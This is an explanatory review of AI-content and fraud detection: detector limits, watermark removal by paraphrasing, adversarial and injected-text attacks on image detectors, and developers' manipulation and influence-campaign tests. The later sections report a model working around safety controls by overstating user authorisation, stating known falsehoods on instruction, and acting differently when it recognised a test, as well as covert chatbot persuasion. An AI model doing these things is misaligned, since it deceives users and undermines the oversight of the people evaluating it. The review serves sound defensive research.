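Tests of existing generators can't show whether detection will still be possible when generators are much better. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a mathematical limit on how well any detector can separate machine-written text from human text.

### A limit on every detector

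The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text, which is the largest gap between true positive rate and false positive rate that any detector could achieve. If the best possible detector flags 70% of machine-written texts and 20% of human ones, TV is 0.5. TV ranges from 0, when the two kinds are statistically identical, to 1, when no text could come from both sources.

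A detector's TPR can therefore never exceed its FPR plus TV. Drawing that maximum as a curve and calculating the area under it gives the limit:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.5, no detector can have an AUC above 0.875. At 0.1, the maximum is 0.595, not much better than guessing. Keeping false positives rare requires a much larger TV, at least 0.89 for a detector to catch 90% of machine-written texts with an FPR of 1%.

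The theorem holds for any two sources, including cameras and image generators. But it predicts that detection will fail only if better generators also have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from natural content. Tewari points out that nothing prevents AI output from coming arbitrarily close to natural content, but the evidence that this is happening is thin. Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger models came closer to their source in a toy language with three-token texts, and that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to web text. To make the GPT-2 calculation possible, they sorted all tokens into five groups, which hides most of the differences between real texts.

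The TV distance still seems large for long texts, where Pangram's results in the test by Desai and colleagues imply a value of about 0.97 or more. One possible reason is that after chatbots learn to imitate text, developers train them further using people's ratings of their answers. This rewards answers that people like, which are not necessarily typical of human writing.

The difference between human and AI writing also varies with the writer, the model, the prompt and any later editing, as Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?*. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so AI involvement made the essays look more human. Those detectors are old, and researchers who built detectors for one graduate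 admissions test reported near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers.

Watermarking is designed to increase the distance, so a detector with the key can still be accurate under the theorem. But an attacker can reduce the distance again. When Sadasivan and colleagues had a second model paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens several times, the share the detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

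### More text from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to analyze. A social media account may have hundreds of posts, for example. Unless TV is exactly zero, the distance between collections of posts grows toward 1 as the collections get larger. In their formula, the number of texts needed, *n*, grows as follows:

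*n* ∝ (1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUC))

Suppose AI posts differ from human posts only in one verbal habit, which appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.1, and a detector that checks a single post for the habit has an AUC of 0.55. If it counts the habit in 100 posts from one account, its AUC rises to about 0.92. If the rates were 52.5% and 47.5%, the detector would need about 400 posts to do as well.

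Schnell notes that the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the distance shrinks, while Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how much evidence a detector needs to use the distance that remains.

The reply depends on some generous assumptions. Its basic version requires every text to come from the same source and be independent of the others, but posts from one account usually share topics and a style. Chakraborty and colleagues extended the result to related texts, which provide less new information, so the detector needs more of them. They also assume an ideal detector that has the exact probability that each text came from a person or a machine, which no real detector has. The model doesn't cover accounts that mix human and AI posts, and it doesn't help someone who has only a single voicemail to check.

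In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. This supports the idea that combining evidence helps, but the increase is suspiciously large. Under a standard statistical model, a second, equally informative passage would raise the AUC to only about 0.81. The way the researchers built the pairs may also have helped the classifier.

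### Which images give detectors an advantage?

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that if a generator reproduced the distribution of real images exactly, making the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images zero, a detector could do no better than always guess the more common class. The proof doesn't show that generators will ever reach that point.

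Their experiments are more informative. They trained the same type of generator on each of 19 collections of small images, then trained six detectors on each generator's output. They measured a collection's complexity by how much a lossless compression program could shrink it. The table shows four of the collections, with the average accuracy of all six detectors and the accuracy of the strongest, a large pretrained network that they retrained in full.

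| Collection | Compressed size (share of original) | Average accuracy | Strongest detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 40% | 76.3% | 94.8% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 54% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 70% | 89.1% | 99.9% |
| Food (Food101) | 75% | 84.8% | 99.9% |

Aczel and colleagues conclude that detectors do best on moderately complex images, because the generator copies simple images almost perfectly and the variety of very complex ones hides its mistakes. The explanation for complex images applies mainly to weak detectors, since the strongest one was almost perfect on them. The explanation for simple images is more convincing, although the four simplest collections are also all grayscale, which may have made detection harder.

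Detection accuracy on medical scans also rose as image width increased from 32 to 128 pixels, because the generator was worse at producing fine detail. An investigator with the original file may therefore have an advantage over one with a small copy from social media.

Despite the paper's title, the detectors won most of these contests. They had an important advantage, since the researchers trained each one on output from the same generator they tested it against. The researchers also used only one type of generator and mostly tiny images, and they didn't track how well detectors worked as generators improved.

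### Does a fraudster always have to ask?

The main reason to expect content signals to outlast artifacts is that better generators can leave fewer artifacts, but they don't remove a scammer's need to obtain money, a password or access to a computer. Artifacts can shrink even when nobody is trying to evade a detector, because training a generator on real photographs or speech pushes its output closer to them.

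Phishing emails offer some support, since scammers apparently vary their stories much more than their requests. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. No theme accounted for more than 21.3% of the emails, but 73.0% asked the recipient to visit a link. However, honest companies often send links too, and the collection contains no harmless emails, so it can't be used to measure how well this request separates phishing from ordinary mail.

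Scammers can also move the request to another channel. Among phishing emails about invoices, the share that told recipients to make contact offline, typically by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. The comparison uses a separate historical collection, so some of the change may come from which emails it includes. A recipient who calls hears the real request in a conversation that an email filter can't monitor. Other emails keep the message short and put the story in an attached PDF, so a filter that reads only the message has little to analyze.

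Links create a similar gap. *PhishLumos* (2025) reports that automated scanners could not retrieve the phishing content from 77.0% of the web addresses in its collection. Some failures were access errors, and others were due to cloaking, in which a site shows harmless content to scanners and the phishing page to victims.

A scammer can also delay the request or split it into smaller steps. In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) labeled the scammer's lines in 5,645 synthetic Chinese scam calls. Requests for personal information appeared in 85.8% of the calls, but demands for money appeared in only 6.4%. Real scams probably include a demand for money more often, since the scammer had only about six lines per call on average in this dataset. Still, a detector that flagged calls only after a payment demand would have missed most of these calls.

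Lee and colleagues trained models to predict harmful requests before they occurred. Given one call that reached a demand for money and one that didn't, their best model rated the first as riskier 92% of the time. GPT-4o, which wasn't trained on these calls, did so 64% of the time. The early part of a synthetic call evidently contains useful clues. But every call in the test was a scam, so the results don't show whether the model would raise false alarms about honest callers.

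Slow scams are also common outside the lab. Romance scams, which may take weeks to reach a request, grew by about 168% a year in the Reddit collection behind *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*. Adnan and colleagues point out that existing phishing benchmarks use short, single messages and don't capture this gradual buildup.

A fraudster must eventually ask for something, but can often do so where the detector has no access, or after the victim has stopped listening to warnings. This weakens the argument that the need to ask keeps fraud detectable. The argument also doesn't cover propaganda that asks for nothing.

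### Honest requests that look the same

The theorem also applies to content detectors. For them, the relevant TV is between deceptive and honest persuasion, and it may be small, as when the supplier and the impostor send identical emails about new bank details. If honest companies and scammers write with the same language models, their messages may become more alike in other ways too.

Content signals are not guaranteed to last, but a scammer may lose more by weakening them than by reducing generation artifacts. A company that improves its voice generator reduces artifacts for all its users, including scammers. To make a scam read like an honest message, however, a scammer may have to give up features that help the scam succeed, such as a deadline, an unusual payment method or a demand for secrecy. Honest organizations can also make scams easier to distinguish by changing their own behavior.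 If a bank never asks for passwords by phone, any caller who does so in its name is suspect.

The person receiving the message can increase the distance by asking questions. Schnell extends the theory to conversations in which each question can depend on the previous answers. If both kinds of speaker are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − the largest TV that any questioning strategy can produce)

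The best strategy for choosing questions as the conversation develops is at least as good as the best fixed list, because the questioner could always ignore the answers and follow that list. Schnell discusses a teacher who questions a student about an essay, but the same reasoning applies to the clerk whose questions separated the real Maria from the impostor. An artifact detector that analyzes a finished recording can't ask questions to create new evidence.

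No published study seems to have run both kinds of detector on the same items over several years, so the comparison relies on separate studies, such as CONVEX for images and Chen and colleagues' benchmark for phishing, which use different media, targets and measures. Even *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, which covers more than five years of scams, tested only text and link detectors. A direct comparison would need items labeled separately for origin and deception, and frozen detectors of both kinds.

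### Combining artifacts with what an image shows

If both methods have weaknesses, a system might do better by combining them. Levy and Liebmann (2024) argued this for deepfake images in *Nearly Solved?*, a student course paper comparing two detectors. One scores patches of nine by nine pixels, and the other builds on CLIP, a model that connects images with text and responds more to what a picture shows.

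Levy and Liebmann attacked both detectors with a program that made small changes to the pixels of a fake and kept the changes that lowered the detector's score. About 70% of the fakes that the patch detector had caught then got past it, compared with about 30% for the CLIP detector. The patch detector was more accurate before the attack, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.64 for the CLIP detector, but its AUC fell to 0.22 while the CLIP detector's fell to 0.56.

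Levy and Liebmann also asked GPT-4o whether images from a harder collection were real or fake. It had an AUC of 0.73, while the patch and CLIP detectors had 0.49 and 0.59. But when they added faint text suggesting that each image came from a set of genuine pictures, GPT-4o changed its answer on 6.6% of the fakes it had caught. They expected a pixel-based detector to resist this trick, so they proposed combining the two approaches, but they didn't build or test the combination.

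Later work supports the idea that the two approaches fail on different images. *Align, Don't Blend* (2025) reports that heavy compression and similar damage reduce the detection rate of artifact detectors by 16% or more, even on obviously implausible images. Detectors that look for implausible content, by contrast, miss realistic fakes that still contain pixel traces.

*TranX-Adapter* (2026) reports that several combined detectors have achieved notable gains, but that the method of combination matters. When developers feed both sets of measurements directly into a language model, the model gives all the artifact measurements nearly equal weight because they are so similar to one another. *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains* (2025) combines the outputs of two general vision models instead of using hand-designed artifact filters.

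All these systems still detect only whether a machine made an image. The part that analyzes meaning might pick up a hand with six fingers, but it doesn't check for a suspicious request. Their gains are therefore poor evidence of how much an artifact detector would add to a scam detector.

### How much does a second signal add?

The gain depends on each signal's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the signal is among scams as among harmless items. If the signals are independent within each group, their ratios multiply:

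odds of a scam = base-rate odds × script ratio × artifact ratio

Suppose 1% of the phone calls that a filter checks are scams, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. A script detector flags 80% of scams and 2% of harmless calls, so its flag multiplies the odds by 40. An artifact detector flags 60% of scams and 20% of harmless calls, so its flag multiplies the odds by 3. A call with both flags has odds of 120 to 99, or about a 55% chance of being a scam.

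Some years later, the artifact detector flags only 40% of scams because generators have improved. It also flags 30% of harmless calls because more honest callers use synthetic voices, so its ratio has fallen to 1.33. The table shows the probability that a call with a suspicious script is a scam.

| Artifact result | Artifact ratio of 3 | Artifact ratio of 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 55% | 35% |
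| Not checked | 29% | 29% |
| Not flagged | 17% | 26% |

At first, the artifact flag almost doubled the probability, but later it added only about 6 percentage points. Combining the signals can also help a scammer who hires an actor or uses a generator that the detector doesn't recognize, because a call without an artifact flag looks safer (bottom row).

Retraining the artifact detector might not restore its value. If 60% of scams and 45% of harmless calls used synthetic voices, even a perfect artifact detector would flag scams at only 1.33 times the rate of harmless calls.

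The results also depend on how the filter combines the two detectors. With the original rates, a filter that blocks a call only when both detectors flag it catches 48% of scams, and a scammer can get through by fooling either one. A filter that blocks a call when either detector flags it catches 92% of scams, but only about 4% of the calls it blocks are scams. The script detector alone catches 80% of scams, and 29% of the calls it flags are scams.

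These figures assume that the two detectors make independent mistakes, which may be too optimistic. Honest companies might use synthetic voices mainly for payment reminders, whose scripts resemble scams. If the artifact detector flagged 40% of the harmless calls with a suspicious script, instead of 20%, a call with both flags would have only a 38% chance of being a scam, even with the better artifact detector.

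## What does the comparison imply for overseeing AI outputs?

The evidence that detectors need is split among parties that rarely share it. A company that runs an AI model can read the request that produced a scam email but usually doesn't know who received the email. The email platform can compare the message with millions of others. The recipient has only the email, but may know that its story is false.

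| Overseer | What they can see | Most useful signals | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Prompts, whole conversations, outputs | Requests to deceive; patterns across conversations | Access to private conversations; flags on legitimate requests |
| A platform | Posts and accounts | Coordination, reuse, account history, watermarks | Tracking of users' behavior; flags on genuine groups |
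| The recipient | One message or call | Requests, evasive answers, refusal of a check | Time, and some awkwardness with honest callers |

A developer's best evidence of misuse is often the user's request. If a user asks for a bank's security warning with a link to an unrelated website, the developer has a clue that may not be apparent in the finished email, and it can refuse to write the email. Of the 18 defenses against AI-written phishing that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 15 act after the text is generated. But a company that trains its staff to recognize phishing might make the same request, and the developer can't see what happens to the text once the user copies it. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, its developer sees neither the request nor the email.

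This access seriously intrudes on privacy, because people discuss their health, money and politics with chatbots. Screening conversations also produces many false alarms, since most are harmless. If one interaction in 10,000 is an attack, even the defense in Ho and colleagues' example, which disturbs only 1% of legitimate interactions, is right in 0.9% of its interventions. If a developer suspended an account after every flag, almost all the suspended users would be innocent. It makes more sense to use a classifier that needs little compute to choose conversations for closer review, which also limits how many a person reads.

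Platforms can look for coordinated accounts. This helps against propaganda that contains no request, but it can also flag activists and other genuine groups. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the platform can't read the messages, though it may still know which accounts contact each other.

The recipient has the least data but can ask questions. Software that helps during a call needs access to the conversation, and Ho and colleagues note that how much privacy is lost depends on what the software checks. A callback can verify a caller's identity without storing anything the caller said, but software that looks for evasive answers or pressure has to process what both people say. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues recommend getting consent, processing data on the user's device and keeping as little of it as possible. They also suggest starting with a light check of the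 transcript and adding slower analysis only when needed.

### When the developer already knows that an AI wrote it

Developers have to decide whether their model's output manipulates the person reading it. They already know the output is AI-generated, so they don't need an artifact detector and would learn nothing new from the labels that some laws now require.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. A chatbot that tells a smoker about the health benefits of quitting is using rational persuasion, but if it invents a deadline for quitting, it is manipulating the smoker, even though the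 advice is good.

Researchers at Google DeepMind separate two kinds of harm. *Process harm* comes from the attempt to bypass someone's judgment, whether or not it works. *Outcome harm* occurs when the attempt succeeds and the person ends up with a belief or decision that is bad for them. A developer can look for process harm in a transcript, but has to study people to measure outcome harm.

### How developers test for manipulation

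In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for severe AI risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework sets a capability threshold at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so contribute to severe harm.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 discussed an issue with a chatbot told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and asked participants whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

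Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behavior more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older model, even in simulated conversations where it was told only to help the user decide. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Outside testers tried about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers.

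Akbulut and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Pro in a much larger study of 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal. In one condition, the model was told to use manipulative techniques. In another, it was told not to deceive or invent information. A third group instead read cards that favored one side.

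A language model checked the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when there was a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate.

More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. In the policy test, both versions changed minds more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attacks on an outside group were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting. Still, developers can't determine how much influence a model has by counting its manipulative techniques.

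The results also varied by topic and country. The chatbot was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. A developer that tests only British participants on politics would therefore learn little about how its chatbot influences people when it gives financial advice in India.

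Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on an early form of the test, describes a simulated social media platform with moderation and opposing users, where one task is to discourage people from voting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves the company without a clear answer about this capability.

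Safeguards may prevent a released model from using this capability. Anthropic has introduced a test of longer conversations about elections, in which Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8. But according to the Mythos 5.1 card, that model more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. A business that wants its chatbot to mislead customers would give such instructions.

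Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's behavioral audits of Mythos 5.2, in which a judge rated evidence from the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model apparently recognized a test and this shaped a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes behavior. The audits cover much more than manipulation, but the problem is a reason for developers to monitor real use as well.

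Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models. In fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 outputs it checked, it found problems such as the model working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. It found no long-term strategic deception. These results are somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic also rates the model among the most capable it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without being detected.

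### Persuasion that doesn't look like a scam

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

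The AI's main advantage was apparently how much information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

A content detector built for fraud would find little in such a conversation. This kind of persuasion needs no deadline, secrecy or payment, and a good answer to a factual question can also contain dozens of claims. In a separate study, participants donated 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children when the appeal came from an AI model than when it came from professional canvassers. They also rated the AI higher on all seven persuasion methods the researchers asked about, including building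 up to larger commitments. These ratings may partly reflect how convinced people felt, but they suggest that an honest, effective appeal can set off a detector that looks for persuasion tactics.

Accuracy is more useful to check, but the participants were bad at judging it. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on those who build and deploy the models. A developer can compare claims with reliable sources, although a misleading selection of true facts would still pass.

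Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would seek out such a conversation with a stranger's political chatbot.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for their own purposes. After the first four weeks, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was instructed to raise the subject only when it fit naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or the economy. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot for those eight weeks, and some of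 them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On a broader measure based on three questions, hidden persuasion did have an effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

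One reason is that the subject seldom came up, and the mentions were short. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Timing also exaggerates the contrast, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the hidden arguments could have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect of hidden persuasion was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

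Someone reviewing messages one at a time would probably miss this campaign. Suppose a user asks how to budget after losing a job, and the answer adds that a basic income would help people in this position. The remark is relevant, and an unbiased chatbot might make it too. The researchers also used a second model to spot mentions that seemed forced, and removed those that came in the last paragraph of a reply.

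One user's whole history would not help much either. Users had an average of three conversations that mentioned basic income if the chatbot argued for it, and 1.8 if it argued against it. If an unbiased chatbot leaned each way half the time, all three conversations would lean the same way in a quarter of histories.

The chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so the two biases would partly cancel out in a measure of average political slant. To find the pattern, a reviewer with many histories would have to group users by their opinions and check whether the chatbot kept taking the other side. With a hundred mentions in each group, a consistent tilt would be hard to explain by chance. But this method requires the reviewer to infer people's political views from private conversations, which is itself a serious intrusion.

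Velez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a less intrusive check in which independent auditors send a chatbot the same prompts over time and look for answers that become more political. The auditors would need realistic prompts. They would also need accounts that express different opinions, because instructions like these depend on what the user believes. If 3.4% of their conversations triggered a mention, 200 conversations would produce about seven, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in a thousand.

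Choosing prompts by topic would make the search more efficient. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from September 2026. Only about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, so a random sample would contain few such conversations.

The best evidence in this case was the hidden instruction. A developer that hosts a model for another company can read that company's instructions, but this doesn't protect users if the developer is the one doing the persuading. Users rated the modified chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, but the difference was about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, far too small for any one user to rely on.

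### Measuring whether a defense prevents harm

Detector scores can't show whether anyone avoided a loss. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Ho and colleagues propose testing defenses on whole scenarios, using four measures. Each scenario specifies the channel, each person's role, the action the attacker wants, the point at which the victim could complete it, and how the scenario ends.

- The *attack prevention rate* is the share of attacks in which the victim doesn't complete the harmful action.
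- The *benign pass-through rate* is the share of legitimate interactions that proceed without unnecessary intervention.
- *Precision* is the share of interventions that respond to real attacks, at a stated base rate.
- The *decision margin* is the time between the intervention and the moment when the victim could act. It is negative if the intervention comes too late.

Suppose a company stages 100 fake calls to get employees to transfer money, and a detector flags 90 of them. In 20 of those calls the warning arrives after the payment, and in another 10 the employee ignores it, so the warnings stop 60 attacks. Employees refuse the transfer in 5 of the 10 calls the detector missed. The attack prevention rate is therefore 65%, although the detector's true-positive rate is 90%.

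Some employees would have refused without any warning, so Ho and colleagues recommend a comparison group with no defense. If employees stop 65 out of 100 attacks with the defense and 35 out of 100 without it, the defense has raised the share of attacks stopped by 30 percentage points.

The scenarios could come from reported cases, staged attacks or language models. Reported cases are realistic but few, and they rarely include a full transcript. Staged attacks let researchers measure what people do, though participants who expect an attack may behave differently. Language models can write many scenarios cheaply, but the scenarios may not resemble real attacks.

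For a fair test, the harmless scenarios should resemble attacks. But ordinary calls are easier to recognize as harmless, so a defense will probably disturb a smaller share of them. Ho and colleagues therefore advise adjusting the pass-through rate to match normal traffic before calculating precision.

The earlier version of the paper suggested between 100 and 1,000 scenarios. That is enough to compare attack prevention rates fairly well, but not to show that false alarms are rare enough for everyday use. Even if a defense handled 1,000 harmless scenarios without a false alarm, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. If one call in 1,000 were an attack and the defense stopped 90% of attacks, as few as 23% of its alarms could then be for real attacks.

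The framework suits fraud better than political persuasion because a bank transfer has a clear decision point and a gradual change of opinion does not. For covert persuasion, a randomized comparison like the one by Velez and colleagues is more informative, although it takes months and can't stop the persuasion as it happens.

### Checking through a second channel

Calling back a number already on file, as the clerk did with Maria's usual number, may be the most dependable defense against impersonation. It doesn't require analyzing artifacts or scripts. An impostor who doesn't control that phone will fail however convincing the voice and script are, so better generators don't weaken this check.

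Ho and colleagues recommend making such checks easy to use at the moment of doubt and requiring a second person to approve large payments. They describe a 2026 case in Japan in which a suspected deepfake applicant for a remote job withdrew after learning that the job required in-person attendance, before anyone had analyzed the video. Later checks linked the applicant's identity details to a real executive.

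A company can apply the rule to every change of bank details, so nobody has to decide which requests look suspicious. If it handles 200 changes a year and each call takes five minutes, the calls take about 17 hours a year. Honest suppliers lose a little time, and the company doesn't need to record or analyze their conversations. Applying the rule to every email or phone call would be impractical, which is why Ho and colleagues suggest concentrating checks on high-value decisions.

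The check fails if the employee uses a number the caller supplied, or if the attacker has also taken over the second channel. It also has to reach the right person. The Canadian woman who lost nearly $900,000 could have called her supposed investment adviser back and reached the same scammers. She would have needed to ask the Bank of Canada whether it backed the investment.

When a chatbot says it is an AI and openly argues for a policy, there is no false identity for a callback to expose. Users can still check its facts against other sources, but the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study showed little sense of when they needed to.
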